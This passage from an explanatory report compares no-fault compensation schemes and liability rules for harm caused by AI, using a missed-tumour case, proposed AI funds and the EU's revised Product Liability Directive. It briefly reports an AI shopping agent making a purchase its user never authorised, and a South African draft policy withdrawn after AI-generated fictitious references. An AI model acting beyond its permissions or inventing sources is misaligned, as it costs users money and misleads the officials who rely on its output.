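New Zealand has the strictest rule. Nobody may sue in a New Zealand court for damages that arise, directly or indirectly, from an injury the scheme covers, and claimants can't avoid this bar by suing for the same damages on other legal grounds. In the Disputes Tribunal's *ACT v ZXI Ltd and ZXH Ltd* (2011), the bar defeated claims based on contract and consumer law. *The Common Law Response to the Accident Compensation Scheme* describes a patient who tried to avoid it by pleading other grounds, including misrepresentation. The court struck out all her claims for compensation because they depended on the mishandling of her medical case, but let her continue with claims for exemplary (punitive) damages, which the law still allows.

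The bar also protects foreign companies, which matters for AI because most developers are based outside New Zealand. In 2016 two people covered by the scheme tried to sue the medical device maker DePuy in New Zealand over its conduct abroad. The judge decided that the wording and purpose of the statute ruled this out, according to vLex's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury*. The statute applies only to New Zealand courts, so a patient could in theory sue an American developer in the United States if a court there agreed to hear the case.

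People whose injuries the scheme doesn't cover can still sue, so a government that narrows cover can expect more lawsuits. John Miller describes a substantial increase in damages claims after a 1992 Act, when people saw the scheme as becoming less generous.

The other systems leave more room for lawsuits. A Swedish patient can sue instead of filing a claim. The *Danish Act on the Right to Complain and Receive Compensation* bars a patient with a right to compensation from suing anyone for the same loss, except under the product liability statute. American workers normally cannot sue their employer, but they can sue other companies. If an AI-guided robot crushed a warehouse worker's hand, the worker could collect workers' compensation and also sue the robot's manufacturer.

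Vaccine claimants must apply to the programme first. They may then sue if they reject its decision, or if they withdraw after waiting more than 240 days for one. Their right to sue is limited, because the US Supreme Court decided in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 Act rules out claims that a vaccine's design was defective. A similar rule for AI would prevent most of the product claims that people now bring against chatbot companies, even though claimants would formally keep the right to sue.

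### Recourse and appeals

A no-fault fund pays without considering fault, but fault can still matter when the fund later tries to recover its money. Sweden's insurers take over the patient's claim against anyone who caused the injury deliberately or through gross negligence, but not against a doctor who was merely careless. They can also take over a product liability claim against a manufacturer. The fund behind the vaccine programme takes over the claimant's legal rights, up to the amount it has paid, but the limits on suing manufacturers make those rights less valuable. ACC has little to take over because the bar on lawsuits removes most claims for compensation.

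The bodies that decide claims also differ in their independence from the payer. New Zealand's ACC both decides and pays. A claimant who disagrees can ask for an independent review and then appeal to the District Court. In Sweden, Löf, the insurer of publicly financed care, decides claims against the regions whose hospitals it insures. A patient can ask for an opinion from the Patient Claims Panel, which must include representatives of patients' interests, and can also go to court. Denmark separates the two roles. The association Patienterstatningen decides claims, and the regions and insurers pay, according to a legal note from Region Nordjylland. Appeals go to the Ankenævnet for Patienterstatningen, a board whose meetings the parties do not attend, according to its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2025). In Norway, hospitals and doctors have no right to appeal. NPE, the Norwegian compensation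 body, explains in *When a patient incurs an injury* that its job is not to apportion blame.

The vaccine programme looks the most like a court. Special masters, who are officials of the US Court of Federal Claims, hear each case, and the government is the opposing party. The court's judges can review their decisions, and further appeals go to the Federal Circuit. Claimants usually hire lawyers. The programme pays the lawyers' fees separately from any compensation, even when a claim fails, as long as the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

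| | New Zealand accident scheme | US vaccine programme | Swedish and Danish patient insurance | US workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Started** | 1974 | 1988 | Sweden 1975, Denmark 1992 | Most states 1911–1921 |
| **Covers** | Accidents, work-related disease, treatment injuries | Injuries from listed vaccines | Avoidable injuries from health care, some infections and accidents | Injuries arising from work |
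| **Main test** | Did an accident or treatment cause the injury? | Did a listed vaccine cause the injury? | Would an experienced specialist have avoided it, or did equipment fail? | Did the injury arise out of and in the course of employment? |
| **Payments** | 80% of earnings, care, some lump sums | Care, earnings, capped sum for pain and suffering | Same basis as court damages, minus a deductible | Part of wages, medical care |
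| **Who pays** | Employers, earners, vehicle owners, taxpayers | Tax on each dose | Regions and private care providers | Employers |
| **Can claimants sue?** | Not for compensation | Only after applying, with limits | Sweden: yes. Denmark: mainly under product liability law | Not the employer, but others |
| **Appeals** | Independent review, then courts | Judges of the claims court, then Federal Circuit | Sweden: panel opinion or court. Denmark: appeals board, then courts | State commission or court |
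| **Recourse** | Very limited | Takes over claimant's rights | Gross negligence, intent, product liability | Usually a share of what the worker wins from others |

### The missed tumour in New Zealand

The claim would start with the patient's own doctor, who can file it for the patient. ACC then investigates, which can take time, according to its *Treatment we can help pay for*. Nobody needs to know at this stage whether the software, the radiologist or the hospital was responsible.

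The patient must have a "treatment injury", and the 2001 Act defines treatment broadly enough to cover a missed tumour in several ways. Treatment includes diagnosis, failure to treat in good time, the failure of any equipment, device or tool used in the treatment process, and the use of administrative systems that directly support treatment. The last of these might apply if the hospital had told its radiologists to spend less time on scans the tool had cleared. The Act does not mention AI, but nothing in the definition limits a tool to physical equipment. Even if a tool that misses a few tumours has not "failed", the wrong diagnosis still counts as treatment.

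On the statute's wording, ACC's scheme already covers injuries from AI errors in medical care on the same terms as injuries from human errors. ACC's guidance for health providers is consistent with this reading, though it deals with providers' duties rather than patients' cover. According to ACC's *FAQs for Working with AI in healthcare* (2026), the provider remains responsible when an AI tool gives bad advice or causes harm, and that responsibility does not pass to the developer. ACC does not approve or certify the tools.

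Under those terms, ACC would still refuse cover if the tumour could not feasibly have been found on the first scan, a limit that AustLII's *Treatment injury* traces to a 2009 decision. It would also refuse if the underlying cancer wholly or substantially caused the harm, or if the delay was due solely to a decision about resources, such as one that left too few scanners. *ACC and treatment injuries*, a viewpoint in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*, criticises the number of legal tests that injured patients must pass.

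If the claim succeeds, ACC pays for the harm the delay added but not for the cancer itself, because that is an illness. Suppose a small operation would have been enough a year earlier, and the patient now needs chemotherapy and months off work. ACC would help with the extra treatment and replace 80% of lost earnings after the first week. If the patient died because of the delay, a partner and children could receive weekly payments. In New Zealand, the patient could not claim damages from the developer, however carelessly it had tested the tool, but could still bring a claim to punish reckless conduct.

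### The missed tumour in Sweden and Denmark

A Swedish patient would report the injury to Löf online. *Compensation for healthcare injuries*, from Sweden's official health guide 1177, lists incorrect diagnoses and faulty equipment among the causes that can lead to compensation, even if no individual is to blame. The patient generally has ten years from the injury to challenge a refusal in court.

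For an incorrect diagnosis, Löf would ask whether an experienced specialist would have found the tumour. If so, it makes little difference that the radiologist relied on a blank result from the software. For equipment failure, that test does not apply, but the patient needs evidence that the tool failed. This route matters most when the tumour was too faint for a specialist to find but a properly working tool would have caught it. Such cases should become more common as AI tools improve.

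In *Patientskadeersättning i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder*, a student thesis from Lund University, Sitell (2025) applies the Swedish rules to AI that misreads mammograms. Sitell finds that patients would struggle to prove that an opaque system was defective and that the defect caused their injury. The thesis proposes a presumption in the patient's favour, a power for courts to order the manufacturer to hand over logs, and a revised specialist test for diagnoses that no longer depend on human specialists alone. A student thesis carries limited authority, but its analysis is convincing. The Swedish scheme covers these injuries in principle, but claims based on defective equipment are hard to prove because the evidence belongs to the developer.

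Denmark's regions already use AI to help assess breast cancer screening images, according to Danske Regioner's *Vi skal skabe et godt og effektivt sundhedsvæsen* (2024). Under rules similar to Sweden's, a patient may qualify for compensation for a wrong diagnosis if an experienced specialist would have acted differently or if technical equipment failed. Health staff who learn of an injury that may qualify must tell the patient and help with the claim. This duty would be especially useful to a patient who does not know that software examined the scan.

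In Denmark, a patient can still sue the developer under product liability law if its software is a product. If it isn't, a patient entitled to compensation appears to have no claim against the developer for the same loss, even if the developer was negligent. The region that paid might still seek its money back from the developer, since the special limit on recourse protects health care providers rather than their suppliers. Mikkelsen, Petri and Bak (2026) note in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that the current Danish statute does not expressly cover software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so many tools now in hospitals will remain under the old rules.

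These schemes were also written for care provided by medical staff. New Zealand requires treatment from, or at the direction of, a registered health professional, and Sweden defines health care by the personnel who carry it out. Someone who uploads a scan to a chatbot at home and is wrongly reassured would probably not qualify in either country. Denmark's rule is somewhat broader. It covers examinations carried out in a hospital or on its behalf, which could include a scan that a hospital's software reads alone, but it would not cover the chatbot user.

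## What compensation funds have been proposed for AI harm?

Some existing funds, such as New Zealand's, cover certain AI errors, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Legal scholars, an advocacy group and one government have proposed funds specifically for AI, but none of these exists yet.

### Self-driving cars and shopping agents

The most detailed proposal is a federal fund for deaths and injuries caused by fully autonomous vehicles, which the law professor Tracy Pearl sets out in *Compensation at the Crossroads*. The fund would pay victims while American courts settle who is liable when software is driving. Pearl argues that this may take decades, and that the uncertainty could make the cars expensive or impossible to insure. The fund would not cover property damage, because Pearl fears those claims would overwhelm it. It would also exclude cars that a human is supposed to supervise,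 so the victims of the Tesla crash in *Benavides* would not have qualified.

The money would come from a sales tax on each autonomous car, split between buyer and seller. Pearl estimates that the fund might pay out $2 billion a year. If Americans bought 7.4 million autonomous cars a year, a forecast for 2040, the tax would be $270 per car. With 2.5 million sales, it would be $800. Pearl calls these figures extremely speculative, and the $800 figure assumed sales in 2020, when nobody could buy a fully autonomous car. A sales tax would also raise little from a company that runs its own robotaxis instead of selling them.

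Victims would have to apply to the fund before suing, as vaccine claimants do. They could accept its offer and give up the right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer and programmer, or reject the offer and go to court. They could still sue anyone else who contributed to the crash, such as another driver.

Manufacturers could choose whether to join Pearl's fund. Those that did would have to share data with the federal road safety agency, which could require them to disclose security flaws or fix a design by a deadline. Pearl offers these conditions as an answer to the main objection, that companies with less to fear from lawsuits have less reason to make their cars safer. The answer is reasonable if the agency has enough engineers to understand the data and is willing to expel a large manufacturer that ignores its instructions.

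Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests starting with a much smaller pilot fund, which could cover unauthorised transactions by AI financial agents above a minimum amount. Victims would have to show that the agent made the transaction without permission, but not that its developer was careless. Companies would contribute to the fund. People with severe losses might keep the right to sue, as they do under no-fault car insurance in some American states.

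The agent's purchase of eggs for Fowler looks like an ideal test case, although $31.43 might fall below the fund's minimum. It also shows how disputes could arise. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details, but he had never agreed to let it buy anything by itself. Another customer might give an agent vague instructions and then regret the purchase. The fund's staff would need the agent's logs to tell the two cases apart. A pilot like this would be cheap to run, but its results would be of limited use in planning a fund for patients whose tumours AI had missed.

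### Harm that courts cannot assign to anyone

Other proposals respond to a gap in the law. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, point out that defendants generally have to pay only for harm they could have foreseen. Some machine learning systems behave in ways their developers could not have predicted, so a victim may have no claim against anyone.

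One proposal is modelled on deposit guarantee schemes, which repay savers when a bank fails. Each sector, such as health care or finance, would have its own AI guarantee scheme, run by an existing regulator. AI companies would pay into it in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Taxpayers and users would normally pay nothing. Victims who accepted compensation would give up the right to sue.

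The schemes would pay when nobody could have foreseen the failure or the harm, or when a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. The patient with the missed tumour would have to rely on the second ground, because people already know that scan-reading tools miss some tumours. The first ground would also bring back some of the disputes that make lawsuits slow, because the fund would have to decide what a developer should have foreseen, and lawyers can argue about that at length.

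Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also make negligence harder to prove. Under the Hand formula, which some American courts use, a defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L) exceeds the cost of the precaution (B). Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of AI (U) to that cost, so a victim would have to show that P × L > B + U.

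Suppose extra testing of the scan tool would cost $100,000 and prevent an expected $150,000 of harm. Skipping the tests would normally be negligent. But if the court put the tool's social value at $60,000, the developer would win, and the patient would have to turn to the fund. This change is hard to justify, because the tool would be at least as valuable to society with proper testing.

A 2024 proposal for a European Union fund avoids the question of foreseeability. The fund would cover deaths, physical injuries and medically recognised psychological injuries caused by systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. Claimants would not have to prove that the system was defective. The companies that put these systems on the market would pay for the fund, or their distributors would if the companies were based outside the EU. People could still sue for other losses, and the fund might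 be able to recover its money from a company that was legally responsible.

The scan tool would probably qualify, since the high-risk category includes many medical devices that contain AI. A job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejected would get nothing, because the fund would pay only for personal injury, even though much hiring software also counts as high-risk under the Act. The main objection is again that companies might take less care, and the proposal leaves that question to further research.

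### Public money for public experiments

Many governments run regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let companies test new products on real customers under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Tran argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that a government that sets up a sandbox shares responsibility for any harm and should therefore finance a no-fault fund for the victims. At present, the companies usually bear the whole cost. The EU makes them liable for damage to third parties, and Utah rules out claims against the state.

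Sandboxes can also make it harder to sue. An injured person can often use a violation of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, but not if the regulator has suspended the rule. Under Tran's proposal, the person would only have to show that the AI system caused the harm. The fund would operate alongside strict liability. Regulators and developers could use its claims records to find recurring faults. Tran also wants to protect small companies in poorer countries, since these companies might avoid sandboxes if a single claim could ruin them.

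One objection is that taxpayers would pay for companies' mistakes and companies might become careless. Tran replies that deterring carelessness and compensating victims are separate goals, so a government can use different tools for each. That is true, but the government would still need another penalty that deters carelessness. In a shorter companion paper, Tran leaves open whether the fund would supplement or replace lawsuits, and how governments and companies would share the cost. The reply can't be judged without those details. Tran also concedes that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI, which weakens the comparison with the vaccine programme.

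### Medical AI and the right to hold someone to account

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that AI is another reason to adopt no-fault compensation for medical errors in general. They consider only AI systems that advise health professionals, like the scan tool. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie proposes a narrower no-fault fund for injuries from medical AI, modelled on the US vaccine programme.

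Sie bases this plan on civil recourse theory, which is usually a reason to object to such funds. According to this theory, developed by the American legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, injury law exists to let victims hold the people who wronged them to account. A fund can replace the money a victim would have won in court, but not the power to make the wrongdoer answer for what it did. If a levy on the whole industry pays for the missed tumour, most of the money comes from companies that had nothing to do with it, and the developer that caused the harm might never hear about the patient.

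Sie replies that many patients harmed by AI have not been legally wronged. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all met their duties, none of them owes the patient an answer, however serious the injury, so a fund would take nothing away from the patient. Sie rejects strict liability for the same reason, since it would hold companies to account when they had done nothing wrong.

A no-fault fund works well when everyone was careful. It works less well if the hospital had told its radiologists to hurry over scans that the tool had passed. A patient harmed as a result could hold the hospital to account, but a programme like the one for vaccines would make the patient apply to the fund first and might restrict a later lawsuit. The fund could not exempt such patients without investigating who was at fault, which a no-fault fund is meant to avoid.

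Sweden's approach, which lets patients choose between claiming compensation and suing, handles the objection better. The objection also matters less in practice, because most lawsuits end in a settlement with no admission of liability. But patients who want a public hearing could still ask for one.

### South Africa's superfund

South Africa's government made the broadest proposal. Its draft national AI policy, published in the Government Gazette (2026) on 10 April, called for an "AI Insurance Superfund" to compensate people and organisations harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine. The draft listed the fund under legal remedies for deepfakes and defamation, so the government may have intended it to cover more than physical injuries.

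The draft gave few details. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) asks who would count as an affected person, how the fund would calculate compensation and who would pay for it. The law firm presumes taxpayers would, and questions this when public finances are already strained. The fund would also be difficult to staff. Schutters, in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa’s AI governance landscape?*, quotes the technology entrepreneur Kaveer Beharee, who says existing regulators lack the staff and technical knowledge to enforce even the current data protection law. The superfund would need similar expertise to decide whether AI had caused a claimant's loss.

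The government chose the Road Accident Fund as its model. That fund uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured in road crashes. The choice is surprising because the fund is not no-fault, and claimants generally have to prove that a driver was negligent. If the superfund copied this rule, it would fail the people it was meant for, those who cannot establish who was at fault.

The Road Accident Fund is also in financial trouble, and The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* calls it "embattled". Its income has long fallen short of what it owes claimants. It changed its accounting method, which removed most unsettled claims from its balance sheet, and the Auditor-General declined to give an opinion on the resulting accounts. A fund for AI would have to set its levy with far less information than a road accident fund, which has decades of crash statistics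 to draw on.

The draft policy lasted just over two weeks. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list included sources that did not exist, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). DLA Piper says at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, and infers that the drafters used AI without checking its output. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

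A new version of South Africa's AI policy is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and the public will be able to comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). Van Rooyen reported in July that it will offer guidelines and let individual sectors write their own AI strategies (2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). A single national superfund would not fit easily into that approach, but there is no public text to check. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to discuss it (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

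### When does an injury count as an AI error?

Every fund for AI harm needs a way to distinguish AI injuries from other injuries. The vaccine programme has an official list of vaccines, and medical records usually show who received which dose and when. AI's role in an injury is harder to isolate, because one program may have scheduled the patient's scan, another sharpened the image, a third marked the suspicious areas and a fourth drafted the report. A fund that accepts any involvement of AI could end up covering much of medicine, but if AI must be the main cause, many claimants will face the same problems of proof as in court.

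Any boundary will also seem unfair to some people. Suppose two patients have identical tumours that their radiologists miss, but only one radiologist used an AI tool. An AI fund would compensate only that radiologist's patient. Patients' lawyers would then have a reason to look for software in every case. Compensating all medical errors, as Holm and colleagues favour, avoids this problem, but it's a much larger reform and does nothing for people harmed outside health care.

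The narrower proposals are easier to administer. Coverage would depend on how automated the car was under Pearl's fund, and on the type of transaction under Haykel's pilot. Tran's boundary is probably the clearest, because a regulator knows which products are in its sandbox, but most people harmed by AI would not be covered.

Even when AI was clearly involved, something else may have caused the harm. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economic analysis, examines how well liability rules can work when medical records are imperfect. If the records distinguish the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from the patient's failure to follow advice, the rules can make a developer pay for the errors alone. If they don't, payments large enough to make the developer careful will also insure patients against the results of their own behaviour.

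According to the analysis, developers can also design their products with these records in mind. For example, a scan tool that does not store its output leaves little evidence of what it missed. The analysis is about liability, but a compensation fund would need the same evidence to decide which injuries to cover. The fund's founders should therefore require developers to keep detailed logs as a condition of selling their tools.

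### How much should each company pay?

Haykel calls the lack of data on losses a critical bottleneck. If the levy is too low, the fund will run out of money, and if it is too high, it will discourage useful products.

The range of possible levies is wide. Suppose hospitals use the scan tool a million times a year, and the average compensable injury costs $100,000. If one scan in 20,000 causes such an injury, the fund will pay 50 claims, or $5 million, and the levy must be $5 per scan before administrative costs. At one in 2,000, the levy must be $50. Past claims would help narrow the range, but they may be a poor guide to a new version of the tool. Haykel suggests a federal system for reporting AI incidents, and sees pilot funds as another way to gain experience.

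A fund could avoid guessing by billing companies after the harm has happened. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer to collect the money in advance, partly because companies may be struggling or no longer exist when the bill arrives after a disaster. They also think a crisis large enough to empty an AI fund is very unlikely. That is less plausible now than it was in 2020, because thousands of products can depend on the same general-purpose model, and one flaw could harm many people at once. A fund would need either large reserves or a government guarantee.

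If joining a fund is voluntary, the safest companies may leave. Suppose three developers cause $1 million, $2 million and $9 million of harm a year, and each pays $4 million, a third of the total. The safest developer would save money by leaving and paying for its own errors. The other two would then have to pay $5.5 million each, so the second would leave as well, and only the most dangerous developer would remain.

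Pearl's proposed fund might lose the safest manufacturers, because manufacturers can opt out and the tax on each car does not depend on how safe it is. Protection from lawsuits would persuade some to stay, since even a careful manufacturer may worry about one enormous verdict, but the safest would still have the least to gain.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would prefer to make membership compulsory, as most financial guarantee schemes do, and to charge companies according to their risk. Compulsory membership stops safe companies from leaving, but risk-based charges require loss data that nobody has yet. A new fund would probably have to start with rough charges and adjust them as claims came in. It would also have to collect from foreign developers. Charging their distributors, as the European proposal would, makes sense for hospital equipment, but many people use AI services directly from a foreign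 company's website, so there is no distributor to charge.

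## What must the injured person prove?

A patient who sues over the missed tumour starts with little more than a report listing the first scan as clear and a second scan that shows a tumour. The hospital and the developer hold almost all the other evidence, including what the tool displayed, which version was running and how well it had done in tests.

### Breach, defect and causation

The claim against the radiologist needs the least technical evidence, mainly new readings of the first scan by other radiologists who do not know what happened later. The hospital's records may also show how the radiologist worked. If they show that the radiologist opened the scan after the tool had passed it and signed the report eleven seconds later, a court may well find a breach.

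To succeed against the developer, the patient has to show careless design, testing or warnings. The patient can do this without explaining how the neural network reaches its results. If the developer's own tests showed that the tool missed one in five tumours close to the heart, and the developer sold it without a warning, that would be strong evidence of a breach even if no engineer could say why the tool missed them. The main difficulty for the patient is obtaining the test results.

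Opacity is a bigger problem in a product liability claim, where the patient must prove a defect. One missed finding is weak evidence of a defect, so the patient's expert would need to run the tool on the first scan and a few hundred similar ones, then compare its error rate with what the developer promised.

Updates can make that test worthless. If the developer has replaced the version that read the scan, the new version may find the tumour, and the developer will say this only shows that the tool has improved. The expert therefore needs the old version, the original image file and the hospital's settings. The settings matter because many tools score each suspicious area and mark only those above a threshold. If the hospital raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, the developer will blame the hospital.

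Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Tran argues that opacity, constant change and long supply chains put claimants at a lasting evidentiary disadvantage.

To prove causation, the patient must show that the radiologist would have found the tumour without the tool's error, and that earlier treatment would have led to a better result. If the hospital's log shows that the radiologist never opened the tool's output, a correct mark would have made no difference, and the claim against the developer fails on the first point.

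| Point to prove | Evidence that would help settle it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist was careless | Fresh readings of the first scan, times at which the radiologist opened and signed it | Hospital |
| The hospital was careless | Instructions to staff, local tests of the tool, earlier complaints, update notices | Hospital |
| The developer was careless | Test results by type of tumour, reports from other hospitals, reasons for releasing the version | Developer |
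| The tool was defective | The version that read the scan, its settings, the original image, the promised error rates | Developer and hospital |
| The error caused the miss | The tool's stored output, a log of whether the radiologist opened it | Hospital, or the developer if the tool runs on its servers |
| The miss caused the injury | Both scans, tissue samples, treatment records | Hospital, though the patient can usually get copies |

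Gaps in these records usually hurt the patient, because the patient has the burden of proof. English courts have also traditionally presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. *Law on AI must be changed to protect injured people* (2026), a statement from Britain's Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), describes product claims over medical AI as notoriously complex, costly and lengthy. The association's members make their living from injury claims, but the table suggests that they are right about the complexity.

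### When statistics are the main evidence

If the logs are missing, the patient may have to argue from error rates. Suppose the hospital's radiologists missed 4 of every 100 tumours before they started using the tool and 6 of every 100 afterwards, with similar patients. Two of those six misses are extra, so the chance that the tool caused any particular miss is (6 − 4)/6, or one third.

Courts in Britain and the United States normally require the injured person to show a chance above 50% that the error caused their harm. Each of the six patients can show only a one-in-three chance, so all six would lose, although the tool harmed two of them. A proportional rule would pay each patient a third of their loss. If each loss is $90,000, the six would receive $30,000 each, and the total of $180,000 would equal the harm the tool had done.

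Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays too much once the tool is bad enough. If misses rise to 10, the chance that the tool caused any one of them is (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, so all ten patients recover full damages, although the tool caused only six of the misses. The developer would pay $900,000 for $540,000 of harm. Patients go from recovering nothing to recovering full damages when misses pass 8, twice the old rate. A proportional rule avoids this jump and makes the total paid match the harm the tool caused, but it underpays the patients the tool harmed and gives money to those it didn't.

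The result also depends on what the tool is compared with. These figures compare it with no tool, but in a product liability case the proper comparison may be with a tool that was not defective. If radiologists using a non-defective tool would have missed only 2 tumours, the chance becomes (6 − 2)/6, or two thirds, and all six patients win.

Overall rates can also understate the harm a tool causes. The tool might help radiologists find two tumours they would have missed, but lead them to overlook four they would have found. The total would still rise from 4 to 6, an increase of only two, but the tool would have caused four of the six misses. Evidence about the individual patient is therefore better than any average. If ten radiologists read the first scan without the tool and nine find the tumour, the tool's blank result probably contributed to the miss.

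Delayed treatment raises the same problem in the second part of causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a patient's cancer treatment and cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because he would probably not have survived long-term even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance, so a patient whose claim fails in Britain could receive a large sum there for the same missed tumour.

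### Jurors who blame the machine

American juries often have to divide fault by percentage, and some jurors may want to give a share to the AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that share when the law does not let jurors assign it to the AI.

Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each of them two of four invented cases. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. Of the 190 participants whose answers on both cases passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

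The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, this participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 could then recover at most $75,000. If the participant had instead moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer, the maximum would have been $90,000.

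In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. But this also happens when a participant simply scales up everyone else's share in proportion. The victim or the user gained more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The 27% figure is the better guide to bias, because using 73% assumes that all of the AI's blame should go to the deployer.

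In the last round, Nguyen and colleagues explained legal rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the compensation. In some states, for example, a victim who is at least half at fault receives nothing. Participants changed their percentages enough to alter the outcome in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned of such rules. The researchers therefore think states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help the victim. The deployer would then have to cover the share of a user who cannot pay, but this would not help in the 23 answers where participants shifted the AI's blame only to the victim.

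Real juries may behave differently. The participants decided without hearing from lawyers or each other, and the first form invited them to blame the AI, which a real verdict form would not. None of the cases involved a doctor reading a scan. The patient with the missed tumour did nothing wrong, so any blame that shifts away from the developer would more likely fall on the radiologist.

### The EU's new product liability rules

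The European Union has changed the rules of proof for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May made the start date one day earlier than in the original text. Tools on the market before that date stay under the old law, although courts may have to decide whether a very large update turns a tool into a new product.

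Software now counts as a product. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, explains that this applies however the provider delivers it, so the rules also cover cloud services and AI systems. The only software the directive excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells another developer's tool under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

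Liability is strict, but the patient must still prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale and, if it was meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The patient could argue that a scan tool exists to prevent missed tumours, and the developer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect it to catch them all.

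Disclosure addresses the patient's lack of evidence. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The order covers only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which matters if the developer would otherwise hand over only raw logs.

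The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the patient has established a defect, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume causation. A last presumption, for opaque systems, applies when the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving the case, for example because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

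The value of the last presumption depends on what "likely" means. German courts normally require much more certainty than 50%, so even a demanding reading would help patients there. In a country where 51% is enough, the presumption adds little unless "likely" means something less. A patient who can show only a one-in-three likelihood would probably fail under either reading. National wording may also matter. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, finds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive does not clearly allow this, so judges may have to decide.

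Developers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although Finland will continue to exclude this defence. They normally also escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it came from a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The developer of the scan tool would therefore not escape liability by proving that the tool worked well until an update in March. It also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a careless radiologist.

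A court can't order a company to disclose a log that no longer exists. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, though the rules for these systems have faced delays. The missed tumour came to light after twelve months. Unless regulators require much longer periods for diagnostic tools, the best evidence may be gone before the patient has symptoms.

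### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Someone who becomes clinically depressed after a false diagnosis of dementia could therefore have a claim, even without a physical injury. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is never used for work.

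Lost money counts only if it follows from one of these kinds of damage, and discrimination by itself does not count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Fowler, whose agent bought the eggs, could not use the directive, and neither could an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. They would have to rely on contract law, discrimination law or ordinary negligence, where the new presumptions don't apply.

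### Which countries are ready?

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since enacted its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry published a draft the same month, but by 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had still not sent parliament a bill. The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create claims between private parties. Until the national law is in force, a patient may have to sue under the old rules, which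 judges would read in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

### The directive the EU withdrew

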